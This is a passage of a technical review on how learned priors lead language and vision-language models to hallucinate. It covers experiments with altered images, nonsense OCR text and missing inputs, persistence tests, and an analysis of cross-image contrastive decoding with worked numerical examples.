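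Their test contains 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question has two supplementary questions, which separately test the model's knowledge of the deciding fact about each scientist. The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2, each at two levels of reasoning and without web access.

Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini to 37.2% for DeepSeek without reasoning. With less reasoning, Claude was wrong on 23.9% of the questions, and in 61% of those cases it had answered both supplementary questions correctly. When the researchers supplied profiles of the two scientists, no model was wrong more than 3.4% of the time, and six of the eight settings produced no errors. The models could compare profiles they were given but didn't always use facts they could recall.

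More reasoning cut Claude's error rate to 6.2% and DeepSeek's to 10.6%. GPT-5.2's changed little, from 11.8% to 10.3%, and Gemini's rose slightly. Gemini's error rate may be low partly because it helped write the questions.

In the second part of the study, the deciding fact is in the question itself, so ignorance of some obscure fact can't explain a wrong answer. A typical question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be at the car wash. On 500 such questions, Gemini was wrong 3.6% of the time, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%.

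It is less clear that learned priors explain these errors. If the errors came simply from a bias toward familiar names, they should be more common when the wrong scientist is the more famous one. Hu and colleagues found the opposite in every model. GPT-5.2 with more reasoning was wrong on 8.2% of the questions where the wrong scientist was more famous and on 13.5% of the rest. The researchers suggest that the misleading associations are more specific, linking a person with an award, an institution or a field. That is plausible, but they had no access to the training text, so they couldn't measure how common these associations were.

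The researchers also offer a proof that the model will favor the more frequent association. The main version assumes that the prompt does not change the relative plausibility of the two candidates, so it largely assumes the failure it is meant to explain. An extended version allows the prompt some influence, but only within a fixed limit. The experiment is good evidence that models fail to use facts they have, but it is weaker evidence that a prior is the reason because, unlike the cipher study, it has no matched questions that differ only in how expected the answer is.

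### Animals with an extra leg

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, made the correct answer unexpected by altering pictures of familiar things. They used image generators to give birds a third leg and dogs a fifth, and to add a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. Other pictures showed flags with a star missing, chessboards with an extra row, and optical illusions redrawn so that the well-known answer was wrong. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

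The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and they gave the usual answer 75.70% of the time. They were right about only 2.12% of the altered animals. GPT-5 and Grok-4, the newest models in the study, did about as badly.

The models could have scored 100% on the unaltered pictures without counting, since "two" is right for any ordinary bird. The fall to 17% may therefore reflect both a misleading expectation and a weakness in counting that the expectation had hidden.

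Removing the background from the altered pictures helps separate these explanations. Average accuracy rose to 38.14%, and the share of usual answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. The surroundings evidently helped trigger the usual answer, but the models were still wrong more often than right without them. The size of the altered detail may matter too, because accuracy was 17.57% for logos on shoes but only 0.44% for badges on cars, and the badges often took up much less of the picture.

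Vo and colleagues also report that a simple classifier could determine the number of legs from the image encoders' output with 95% accuracy, which is evidence that the information reaches the model. This agrees with the blue-banana experiments on models' internal states. Writing the subject's name on the altered picture lowered the models' accuracy by a further 2 to 6 points, as expected if associations with the name were part of the problem.

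Some expectations in the experiment came from the pictures themselves rather than from training. One set of pictures showed grids of dots or tally marks that the researchers had invented, with a single cell that broke the pattern. The models counted the marks in that cell correctly only 22% of the time, and 43% of their answers matched the number that the surrounding pattern implied. Because the models had never learned what these particular grids usually contain, a method that suppressed only learned priors might leave this expectation in place.

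Telling the models to rely only on the details of the image barely helped, whereas a similar instruction produced large gains for Llama 3 on counting and acronyms. Examples of five-legged animals in the prompt didn't help either. With more reasoning, accuracy on some of the questions rose to about 40%, then declined. Two models trained specifically to count did better, averaging 36%.

These figures show that models can fail badly when the right answer is unusual, but none of these studies measured how common such inputs are in ordinary use. Suppose that one animal photograph in 10,000 shows an unexpected number of legs. A model that always gave the usual number would make one mistake in 10,000 pictures. A model that ignored the usual number and counted every time, but miscounted 1% of the time, would make about 100. On a test that contains only altered animals, the second model would score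 far higher.

### What to write when there is nothing left to describe

Describing an ordinary photograph can also lead to a point where the correct continuation is unlikely. Once the description has mentioned everything the model can recognise, it should stop, but the request was for a detailed description and another object would fit in well. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (*Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, ICCV 2025) tested whether this could explain why false objects tend to appear late in long descriptions, which is usually attributed to errors accumulating as the text gets longer.

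Two experiments used 500 MSCOCO photographs and three vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4. One cropped each photograph to roughly the central third of its area. The other kept the full photograph but put two sentences about it in the prompt and asked the model to describe other details. In both experiments, false objects appeared earlier in the description, and adding more sentences to the prompt moved them earlier still. If length alone were responsible, using up the available content in advance should not have made false objects appear earlier.

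Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model is under pressure to give a complete description without repeating itself, and that it invents objects when it runs out of ones it recognises. The inventions aren't random, because when the researchers tried five different prompts on each photograph, about 70% of the false mentions, on average, involved an object that appeared in more than one of the five descriptions.

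A strong association between the scene and the missing object would produce this repetition, but so would a dark shape that the model misreads as a cup every time. The experiment with longer prompts is similarly ambiguous, because the prompt may have covered the obvious objects and left the small or indistinct ones, which are harder to identify whatever the model expects. The study provides good evidence that length is not the whole explanation, but it does not separate learned priors from poor perception.

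The researchers also used the finding to suppress errors. To compile a list of suspect objects, they added "There is also" where the model would have stopped, and asked it to imagine what might lie outside the frame. They then used contrastive decoding with the names of those objects in the contrast run. For LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding, CHAIR-S fell from 52.2% to 41.6%. The share of real objects that the descriptions mentioned hardly changed, from 80.3% to 80.1%, and the average length of the descriptions stayed about the same, so the method seems to have reduced false mentions without just making the model say less.

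### Reading text that makes no sense

Optical character recognition, or OCR, turns a picture of a page into text. Expectations about language can be very useful, because a reader who can't make out one letter can often infer it from the rest of the word. DeepSeek-OCR uses a language model to write out the page from a small number of image tokens. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested how much of its accuracy comes from the picture and how much from the language model's priors.

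They produced images of 112 English pages, then made versions with less plausible text. They replaced key words with absurd ones in one version, shuffled the letters in a tenth of the words in another, and, in the most extreme, filled the pages with strings of random letters in mixed case. The table gives the precision of DeepSeek-OCR's transcriptions in three modes, from Tiny, which uses the fewest image tokens, to Base, which uses the most.

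| Text on the page | Tiny | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 88.0% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| Absurd words substituted | 76.8% | 91.6% | 97.3% |
| Letters shuffled in 10% of words | 76.7% | 86.6% | 94.0% |
| Random letters | 19.8% | 42.1% | 61.7% |

The less visual information the model has, the more it relies on what is plausible, as Bayes' rule implies. Absurd words lowered precision by 11 points in Tiny mode, which gives the model less visual information, but made almost no difference in Base mode. Random letters lowered it by 68 points in Tiny mode and 36 in Base mode.

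Random letters are also harder to transcribe for other reasons, such as the similarity of a capital O and a small one without a word around them. But the pages were legible. PaddleOCR-v5, which recognises characters separately from any modelling of language, fell only from 94.4% to 89.5%. The comparison is not very informative for MinerU, the other system of this type, because it failed to locate the text properly and scored below 10% even on ordinary English. The drop varied widely among systems that write text directly from the image. Qwen2.5-VL 72B fell from 98.7% to 56.8%, while the larger version of MonkeyOCR fell only from 97.4% to 80.0%.

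Liang and colleagues treat the gap between scores on ordinary and random text as a sign that the high scores are partly an illusion, and they describe much of the accuracy in the compressed modes as "linguistic hallucination". That is a fair criticism of a claim that the image tokens preserve nearly everything on the page, but it is a strange name for correct transcriptions. On ordinary English, the prior mostly supplied words that were on the page, which makes it useful in practice. Suppressing it on all text could make Tiny mode much worse at the task people are most likely to use it for.

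The same prior does harm when the page contains unexpected text. DeepSeek-OCR transcribed "ayreadl" as "already", a correction that might be welcome in a tidied copy but is an error in an exact transcription. It also changed "eepetadr", a shuffled "repeated", to "expected", and the clearly printed word "Squeaker" to "Square". The researchers didn't extensively test mathematical formulas, computer code or dense tables. In such material, an unexpected character is often correct, and a reader could not easily notice that the model had replaced it.

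## Experiments that swap the input and see what stays in the output

Most of the experiments with unexpected answers relied on the researcher knowing the right answer. Researchers can also look for a learned prior without knowing the right answer, by changing the input and checking whether the model still writes the same thing. If a model mentions a computer on the desk whichever photograph it receives, the mention can't come from the photograph.

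This persistence test has three steps:

1. Run the model on the real input and record what it predicts at a chosen point, such as the word after "On the desk there is a".
2. Remove or change the input, but keep the question and all the preceding text.
3. Run the model again at the same point and compare the two predictions.

Experiments that swap the input must keep the preceding text the same, because two freely written descriptions soon diverge and leave no matching point to compare. Studies of short answers avoid this problem because only the question comes before the answer.

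The comparison can use the most probable word or all the probabilities, and these can give different results. For example, "computer" might have a probability of 60% without the photograph and 90% with it. The most probable word stays the same, but the photograph has raised its probability. If the output is sampled, the researcher also needs to run each input more than once, because the answer may change by chance.

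Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, define a measure of this kind, which they call grounding:

grounding = average of KL[ p(answer | question, image) ‖ p(answer | question, other image) ]

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. The average is over questions and over pairs of images drawn independently from those that could accompany each question. A model with a grounding of zero assigns the same probabilities to its answers whichever image accompanies the question.

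The researchers also explain why ordinary training does little to prevent this. The best model that ignores the image has a higher training loss than the best model that uses it, but only by the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If 99 out of 100 bananas in the training pictures are yellow and the picture always settles the colour, the difference is about 0.08 bits per question. If half the bananas were green, it would be one bit. Training examples also contain none of the missing or mismatched images that a persistence test uses, so training never penalises a confident answer to one.

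### Removing, corrupting or replacing the input

Removing the picture takes away all the evidence, but the model may then respond that the picture is missing. That response shows how the model handles missing attachments rather than its prior about what is on a desk. Some researchers supply a black image instead. This keeps the format normal, but a black image is also evidence, because "a black rectangle" describes it correctly.

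Adding noise or blur to the input keeps its format and perhaps its rough layout. Some of the evidence may also survive, like the green that showed through the noise in the banana example, so a word can stay in the output because the object is still partly visible to the model. Blur can also change whether the model answers at all. When Ahmed and colleagues blurred valid images, a model they had trained to decline unsupported questions declined 74.8% of the time, up from 22.2%.

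An unrelated photograph is a natural input that keeps nothing from the original, but its own content also affects the output. A photograph of a beach makes "computer" less likely than it would be for an average office. A photograph of another office may also contain a computer, and then the word stays in the output because it is true of both pictures. Averaging over many replacements reduces the effect of any one of them. Zhao and colleagues swap in unrelated photographs at every word as the model generates text. The same idea works for sound, where a speech recogniser is given a recording without speech.

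In one test, the estimate of how often a model answers without evidence varied threefold with the kind of replacement image. Ahmed and colleagues took 1,000 questions from ten fields, including chest X-rays and scanned documents, and paired each with a black image, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from another field. An unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered as if the image supported the question in 73.9% of cases with the black image, 37.5% with the wrong image from the same field and 23.7% with the wrong image from another field.

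Some of that difference comes from the scoring. The language model that judged the answers did not count an answer that correctly described the wrong picture. In a sample that people also labelled, only about 60% of the answers the judge had flagged qualified, so the true rates are probably lower.

### The same conclusion with a random premise

In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) gave models a premise and asked whether a second statement followed from it. For example, the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" implies "George Bush is a politician from Texas". The researchers then kept the names but replaced the relation between them with one chosen at random from another example, so the premise became "George Bush resided in Texas". The second statement is still true, but it no longer follows from the premise,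 so a model that relied on the premise would reject it.

They also asked each model about each conclusion on its own, and used the replies to identify the conclusions it seemed to know from its training text. With random premises, GPT-3.5 wrongly accepted 41.3% of the conclusions it seemed to know and 18.8% of the others. LLaMA-65B was 1.9 times as likely to wrongly accept a conclusion it seemed to know as one it didn't, and PaLM-540B was 2.0 times as likely. Those two models had only had pretraining, so the effect doesn't depend on the tuning that turns a model into an assistant.

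When the researchers checked the random premises by hand, they found that 9.6% happened to support the conclusion. These accidental matches raise the apparent error rate, but they could explain the gap between the two groups only if they were concentrated among the familiar conclusions.

The premise still mattered a lot. GPT-3.5 had accepted 77.6% of the familiar conclusions and 63.6% of the others with the original premises, half of which supported the conclusion, and both figures fell steeply after the swap. The model seems to have combined the premise with what it had memorized, much as vision-language models add up evidence from text and images. Telling it to ignore whether the statements were true lowered the two error rates only slightly, to 39.0% and 17.6%.

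A second experiment reversed the design by changing the names and keeping the relation. "India exports tons of rice" supports "India exports rice", and the inference stays valid when Helsinki replaces India and Granny Smith apples replace rice. But the share of valid inferences that GPT-3.5 accepted fell from 92.3% to 66.5% when the new names were rarely mentioned ones, and to 55.3% when they were common. Part of its original success had evidently come from recognising the names.

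Keeping the same answer after the input changes is a fault only if the change was relevant. In the first experiment, the model often kept its answer when it should have changed it, and in the second, it often changed its answer in response to an irrelevant change.

McKenna and colleagues also replaced the names with placeholders such as "location X", which blocks most memory of particular facts. All three models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to wrongly accept a conclusion when its relation was more common in text than the premise's relation. Favoring the more common relation is a fair rule of thumb in ordinary language, because a specific word like "sprint" implies a general one like "run", and general words tend to be more common. But when the premises are random, the relations' frequency has nothing to do with the right answer.

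### Finding the words that trigger a false statement

The premise study changed one part of the input that the researchers had chosen in advance. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, searched for the part that matters. They began with a false statement a model had made and looked for the smallest group of words in the prompt that would bring it back when everything else changed. The words need not be next to each other. Their score for a group of words is

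association = log [ p(false phrase appears | these words are in the prompt) / p(false phrase appears) ]

This is the pointwise mutual information discussed earlier with contrastive decoding, applied here to groups of words. Nobody can calculate it over every possible prompt, so the researchers made 512 variants of the original prompt by randomly replacing tokens with similar ones. They scored each token separately, kept the 20 best, added one more token to each, and repeated the process.

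The test kept the half of the original tokens that the search had picked out and surrounded them with random tokens, words chosen by the older language model BERT, words chosen by GPT-4o mini, or whole sentences that ChatGPT wrote around them. On average, Llama 70B repeated the false statement 46.5% of the time. When the best standard method for finding influential words chose the same number of tokens, the rate was 19.8%. For the smaller Olmo 7B, the rates were 42.5% and 27.5%.

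The comparison with other methods is more informative than the raw percentages. On one numerical task, Llama repeated the false answer 86.8% of the time, but even the worst alternative method reached 54.4%, so the false answer was likely with almost any selection of words.

In one case the researchers asked GPT-4o to summarise a research paper and gave it only the paper's web address. GPT-4o instead described a much better-known paper, the one that introduced the Adam optimisation method. The search picked out fragments of the archive's address and the first digits of the paper's number. The researchers then put a similar address after a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon, and GPT-4o again named the Adam paper.

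Olmo's training text is public, so Sun and colleagues could run a check that is impossible for most models. For each group of trigger words, they calculated what share of the training documents containing the group also contained the false phrase. This share correlated at 0.72 with how reliably the words triggered the phrase in the model. The result is some of the most direct evidence that an output that persists across contexts reflects the training text, although a correlation across many examples can't establish the cause of any one of them.

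Computer programs first checked the statements against reliable information, and the researchers then searched for triggers only for those that failed. Persistence itself isn't evidence that a statement is false, because the same search would work on a true one. For example, a model that wrote "Paris" whenever "capital" and "France" appeared, whatever the surrounding text, would get an excellent score.

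### Answers about images that nobody supplied

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the input altogether. They wrote 200 questions about pictures, covering 20 subjects, and sent them without the pictures to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models. On average, the models answered more than 60% of the questions without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image was missing. The researchers call such answers mirages. For example, Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate reading "BYR 3342" and a crowd of exactly 98 people.

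The mirage rate depends heavily on the prompt's wording. When the researchers told the models to base statements on the visual evidence, most models gave mirages 90% to 100% of the time. That instruction implies that there is an image, which makes the result less surprising. The models also gave mirages less often in their makers' own chat applications than through developer interfaces, unless the prompt mentioned an attachment.

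The models' answers varied more than their tendency to answer. When asked about a nonexistent tissue slide, GPT-5 identified kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro said a nonexistent newspaper was in Spanish at one setting and in Chinese at another. A single answer given without an image is therefore a poor estimate of a prior. To get a better estimate for medical images, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro the same question 200 times for each of five image types. "Normal" was among the most common findings, but diseases such as heart attacks and melanoma were more common when counted together.

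Across six benchmarks, four models without images kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with them. This figure is not adjusted for lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions, where random guessing would score about 50%, so a model that scored 80% with images would still keep 62.5% of its accuracy by guessing without them.

But guessing can't explain everything. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the benchmark, it beat all the larger models, which were given the X-rays, and outscored radiologists by more than 10%. It must have been using clues in how the questions were written. The priors it learned improved its test score but probably wouldn't help a patient.

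The study also contains evidence that the models use images when they have them. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions, this left 428 of 1,730 questions. GPT-5.1 had got all of these wrong without images, but it got 67.1% of them right with images. That is far too many to be explained by chance differences between runs, so the images must have changed most of its answers.

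On a benchmark of microscope images, the same procedure left 240 questions. GPT-5.1 got only 15.4% of them right with the images, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. One might expect a score slightly below chance if the model often relied on the expectations that had misled it without the image, since the filter keeps only questions on which those expectations led to wrong answers.

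Ahmed and colleagues found a similar separation when they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on ordinary questions with the right images. Its accuracy with the right images rose from 49.0% to 56.2%, but its rate of unsupported answers when the image was black or wrong also rose, from 44.7% to 96.4%.

### What persistence identifies

The table shows how persistence and correctness combine when a researcher swaps the photograph and keeps the preceding text.

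| | Correct for the original photograph | Wrong for the original photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same after the swap | The article "a" after "there is" | A computer that is not on the desk |
| Changes after the swap | A number plate, read correctly | A number plate with one character misread |

"A" and "computer" both persist when the input is swapped, but only "computer" is an error. Both readings of the number plate change with the picture, so the model must be using the picture, but one reading is still wrong. If dirt on the plate makes a B look like an 8, weakening the prior would not help. It could even hurt, because a model would have a reason to choose B if it had learned that plates of this kind always have a letter in that position.

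The test therefore measures whether a word depends on the input, not whether it is true. "Computer" may stay in the output when either of the two office photographs is swapped for another image, even though the word is false for the first photograph and true for the second, where the computer is half hidden.

Comparing probabilities instead of words would help somewhat, since the half-hidden computer should make "computer" more likely than a random picture does. But a dark box on the first desk could have the same effect. The comparison measures how much the picture changed the model's prediction, and a picture can make a wrong word more likely.

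Testing for persistence can also miss harmful priors. The invented plate "BYR 3342" did not come from any picture, and another run might well produce a different number. A researcher who changed the picture between two such runs would see the answer change and could put it in the bottom row of the table, as though the model had read the plate from the picture. Only repeated runs on each input can separate this random variation from real dependence on the input.

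### What else would reveal a harmful prior

A method could also consider the kind of word. Articles and prepositions such as "of" rarely make a false claim about a photograph, so the method could leave them alone whenever they persist. This would protect much of the grammar, though some common short words, such as "no", "two" and "under", can make a sentence false. The kind of word also wouldn't distinguish the two computers, which are the same noun in the same position.

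An external check can separate them. Sun and colleagues used programs to verify statements, and CHAIR uses a list of the objects in each picture. Both need information about the facts or the input from outside the model. In everyday use, that information might come from a second system, which could also make mistakes. Ahmed and colleagues tried a system that scores how well a picture matches a question and rejects poor matches. Placed in front of an unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it reduced unsupported answers to 6.0%, but about a quarter of the questions with valid images then went unanswered. It also checks only whether the picture suits the question, so a photograph of the right office would pass, and the model could still add a computer that isn't in it.

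The third possibility is evidence inside the model. Hu and colleagues found such evidence by asking supplementary questions, which showed that a model often had the fact it failed to use. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked at internal states instead. They reworded each question four times and ran every version with and without its image. They labelled the answer given with the image as mirage-like if the two answers agreed and shared most of their words, and as not mirage-like if the model said it couldn't answer without the image. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from the model's internal states while it had the image.

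Some of the data came in matched pairs, which had the same image and nearly the same question but opposite labels. On these pairs, a basic probe of the main internal state, given one answer at a time, was right 72.2% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 61.2% for the larger Qwen3-VL, compared with 50% by chance. Probes of other internal states sometimes did better. Giving the probe the difference between the two members of a pair raised its accuracy to 91.8% and 77.4%, but a system in use would normally have only one answer to judge.

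These probes also have the limits of the persistence test, because their labels come from such a test. If a model correctly saw two legs on an ordinary bird, but would also have said "two" without the picture, the test would label its answer mirage-like. A probe that predicted the labels perfectly would detect answers that didn't need the image, whether true or false.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages come in two forms: the model either answers from patterns in text, or forms internal representations of visual content that isn't there and answers from those. They have not tested this by intervening in the model. The second form would make internal evidence harder to use, since the model's representation of an imagined computer might look much like its representation of a real one.

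Ahmed and colleagues obtained the strongest separation by training models on black images and wrong images, with a refusal as the correct response. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs, unsupported answers fell from 73.9% to 0.4% on black images and from 23.7% to 3.5% on images from another field. On wrong images from the same field, they fell only from 37.5% to 24.4%. Refusals on valid images rose from 2.6% to 14.8%. The trained model was thus weakest where the wrong image most resembled the right one, such as an office without a computer in place of an office with one.

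## Cross-image contrastive decoding: a test applied at every word

Researchers usually use persistence tests to study a model, but Zhao and colleagues built the test into how the model writes. Before each word, their method, cross-image contrastive decoding, checks how much the model's predictions would change with an unrelated photograph, and uses the result to decide how much to subtract. It needs no further training and no list of correct answers, so in principle it could work on any photograph.

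The paper has several versions with different wording. The results here come from the version whose abstract describes a "dynamic selection mechanism" for deciding which priors to suppress.

### The steps

1. Before writing begins, choose a second photograph that has little in common with the first.
2. Run the model on each photograph, with the same request and the same preceding text, to get two sets of probabilities for the next word.
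3. Calculate D, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets.
4. If log10 D is −4 or lower, ignore the second run and choose the next word in the ordinary way.
5. Otherwise, subtract the second run with a contrast strength of α = 1 − log10 D, raising any value below 1 to 1 and cutting any value above 3 to 3.
6. Add the chosen word to the text and return to step 2.

Zhao and colleagues chose the second photograph by searching 40,504 MSCOCO pictures for the one least like the original. They measured likeness with CLIP, a model that converts pictures into lists of numbers that a program can compare. They wanted an unlike picture because the word for any object in both photographs will score highly in both runs. If both show a person, the subtraction penalises "person" even though the word is correct.

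The divergence in step 3 builds on the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If P and Q are the two sets of probabilities and M is their average, then

D = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

D is zero when the two sets are identical and, with natural logarithms, can't exceed about 0.69. The subtraction in step 5 has the same form as the one Leng and colleagues used with noisy images. Zhao and colleagues also apply the plausibility constraint, which excludes very improbable words.

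Zhao and colleagues report that running the model twice takes only 10% more time and 5% more memory, although it should double the computation. The increase is small because they process the two photographs side by side on one graphics card. A busy server that already fills its hardware with requests from many users would have less spare capacity, so its processing time could come much closer to doubling.

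### From a divergence to a contrast strength

Suppose the model is choosing between two words and gives each a 50% probability when shown the real photograph. The table shows what happens to one of the words as its probability with the unrelated photograph rises.

| D | 1 − log10 D | Strength used | Probability with the unrelated photograph | Probability after step 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 6 | none | 50.4% | 50% |
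| 0.001 | 4 | 3 | 54.5% | 37% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 3 | 64% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 90% | 1% |

The strength jumps from zero to its maximum as D passes 0.0001, stays there until D reaches 0.01, and then declines. So the method subtracts most heavily when the two photographs lead to similar but not identical predictions. When the predictions are very different, the real photograph evidently already has a large effect, and a lower strength is enough. In the last row, a strength of 2 nearly eliminates the word.

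The jump is less drastic than it looks. At a D of just over 0.0001, the unrelated photograph would give the word about 51.4%, and even the full strength of 3 would lower its probability only from 50% to about 46%, because the two sets of scores are nearly identical and almost cancel out.

### Which priors the threshold keeps

Steps 4 and 5 turn Zhao and colleagues' distinction between essential and detrimental priors into a procedure. If the predictions hardly change with the picture, the method treats the prior as essential and keeps it. If they do change, the method subtracts whatever the two runs have in common, which suppresses a word whose score persists when its rivals' scores don't.

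The procedure classifies positions in a text rather than words. After "key", the fragment "board" is almost certain whatever the photograph shows, so the method leaves that position alone. It does the same with "computer" after "a laptop". If the photograph shows no laptop, the error occurred at "laptop", and the method does not correct the word that follows.

The threshold is also strict. When two words are equally likely, a shift of about one and a half percentage points crosses it. Suppose "a" has a probability of 90% after "there is" with the office photograph and 92% with the unrelated one, and "two" has the rest. D is then about 0.0006, so the method subtracts at full strength and "a" falls to 81%. That does little damage, and it isn't entirely a mistake, because the choice between "a" and "two" does depend on the picture. But the method also treats a good deal of ordinary grammar as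 detrimental, and the right word must still be probable enough after the subtraction to be chosen.

A persistence test can't distinguish a very strong harmful prior from grammar if the false word it produces doesn't depend on the picture at all. The models that Vo and colleagues tested on altered animals nearly always gave the usual number of legs. If a model is just as certain of "four" with any picture, D will be close to zero and the method will classify the prior as essential. Removing the threshold wouldn't help, since subtracting identical scores wouldn't change the model's answer.

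### A computer that is absent and one that is half hidden

The hardest cases for the method are words that are both expected and correct. Suppose a notebook is lying on the desk in the photograph of an office with no computer. The model has written "On the desk there is a", and its scores for two candidates for the next word are as follows.

| | Office photograph | Unrelated photograph | After subtraction at α = 1 |
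|---|---|---|---|
| computer | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| notebook | 4.6 | 2.0 | 7.2 |

Ordinary decoding gives "computer" 60% of the probability, although the office photograph doesn't show one. "Computer" scores almost as high when an unrelated photograph replaces the office, so most of its score must come from the text. "Notebook" loses most of its score after the same replacement. Subtracting the scores from the unrelated photograph therefore raises "notebook" to 88%, well above "computer".

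In the second office, a computer is half hidden behind a chair. The description has already mentioned a keyboard, which makes "computer" more likely in both runs.

| | Office photograph | Unrelated photograph | After subtraction at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| computer | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| notebook | 4.6 | 2.0 | 7.2 |

In the second office, which does have a computer, ordinary decoding gave the word "computer" 80%, but now it loses there too. The photograph adds only 0.2 to the word's score in both offices, because the first has no computer and the second has one that is mostly out of sight. With these scores, the procedure would set the strength to about 2 rather than 1, and "computer" would lose by more.

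The method can still name an object that is present if the photograph supports it well enough. At α = 1, "computer" would be chosen for the second office if it scored more than 0.7 above the 5.8 it scores with the unrelated photograph. At α = 3, it would have to score more than 1.65 above. A computer in plain view might easily raise the score that much. The method is therefore most harmful for objects that are expected and present but hard to see, which are also the objects for which a learned prior is most useful.

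The harm in this example is that the sentence leaves out the computer. The sentence is still true because the notebook is in the picture, so its CHAIR score is perfect. Only recall, the share of the objects in the picture that the description mentions, could reflect the omission, and it wouldn't if the next sentence mentioned the computer.

### Why the priors don't simply cancel

Zhao and colleagues justify using an unrelated photograph with an argument that resembles subtracting one set from another. Both runs contain the same language priors, but the first contains visual information about the real photograph and the second about a different one. Removing what the runs share eliminates the priors and leaves the visual information about the real photograph. On this basis, they credit the method with "complete preservation of visual information".

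The second office is a counterexample. "Computer" is in the first set both because the text suggests it and because the picture contains one, so removing it on account of the text also removes a correct observation. An item is either in a set or not, so the argument can't represent a word that the picture supports a little and the text supports a lot.

The subtraction penalizes words that the text predicts less harshly than the argument for it suggests, because it only adjusts their scores. In Bayesian terms, it still counts the prior once and gives extra weight to the evidence from the picture. This helps keep an object that the picture strongly supports, even when the text also predicts it, but it doesn't preserve all the visual information.

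Zhao and colleagues measured how much visual information leaks into different contrast runs. They had a model write descriptions from each method's altered input, such as a noisy picture or a misleading instruction. A second model, Qwen-VL-Max, picked out the words that correctly described the original photograph. The noisy pictures and misleading instructions each preserved more than 30% of the correct words in an ordinary description, while the unrelated photographs preserved almost none. This is a good reason to prefer an unrelated photograph to a noisy one, because a contrast run that still shows the lamp makes the method subtract some of the evidence for the lamp.

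But the measurement misses one way that information about the real photograph can reach the contrast run. The descriptions in that test were generated with no earlier text, whereas during decoding the contrast run also receives everything written so far, which the model generated from the real photograph. After "a keyboard, a mouse and a", the contrast run has good evidence of a computer even if its own picture shows a beach. The method subtracts that evidence even when the keyboard and mouse are real and the evidence is therefore sound.

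### Results on captions

The main results come from descriptions of up to 512 tokens for 500 MSCOCO photographs. Zhao and colleagues chose their settings using a separate set of 500 photographs. The table compares ordinary sampling with the cross-image method.

| Model | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 54.6 → 43.8 | 16.4 → 11.7 | 72.6 → 75.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, larger version | 58.8 → 44.4 | 17.0 → 12.9 | 73.4 → 76.0 |
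| InstructBLIP | 62.6 → 49.8 | 19.5 → 13.7 | 66.9 → 70.3 |
| InstructBLIP, larger version | 65.6 → 44.0 | 21.0 → 11.6 | 62.7 → 65.7 |
| LLaVA-Next | 41.8 → 37.6 | 11.9 → 10.4 | 60.2 → 62.7 |
| Qwen2-VL | 53.8 → 50.6 | 10.0 → 9.4 | 69.4 → 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 41.2 → 39.4 | 11.5 → 9.6 | 65.7 → 68.1 |

The paper's appendix swaps the definitions of CHAIR-S and CHAIR-I, but only the formulas seem to be wrong. Every figure in the CHAIR-S column corresponds to a whole number of captions out of 500, as it should if CHAIR-S is the share of captions with a false object.

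For LLaVA-1.5, the number of captions with at least one false object fell from 273 to 219. Recall also rose, and the captions were only about 3% shorter, so the model didn't avoid errors by saying less. It must have added more real objects than it dropped, despite omissions like the one in the second office. The InstructBLIP result is a little harder to interpret because its captions became 13% shorter, which gives fewer opportunities for a false object. However, CHAIR-I, which depends less on length, fell too.

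The gains are much smaller on the newer models. With the method, Qwen2.5-VL, from 2025, produced 197 captions with a false object instead of 206. If we treat the two sets of captions as independent samples, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about three percentage points. LLaVA-1.5's improvement of 10.8 points is well above that, but Qwen2.5-VL's 1.8 points is smaller. But CHAIR-I and recall improved for all three newer models, so the method probably has some effect on them.

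The smaller gains have at least two possible explanations. The newer models may get more information from the picture, so the prior would determine the word less often. Their remaining errors may also have other causes, such as misread shapes, that subtracting a prior would not correct. We can't determine from the captions alone which explanation is right.

On a second caption benchmark, DetailCaps, the column labels for the newer models' results appear to be out of order. As printed, they give all three models a caption-quality score of around 10, though older models scored above 50 on the same measure. If we reorder the labels so that the scores are plausible, caption quality rose for every model, from 62.6 to 65.1 for Qwen2.5-VL. But the share of Qwen2.5-VL's captions with a false object also rose, from 42.2% to 43.8%. Together with the result on the first benchmark, this suggests that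 the method makes little difference to how many of that model's captions contain an error.

### How much the second photograph matters

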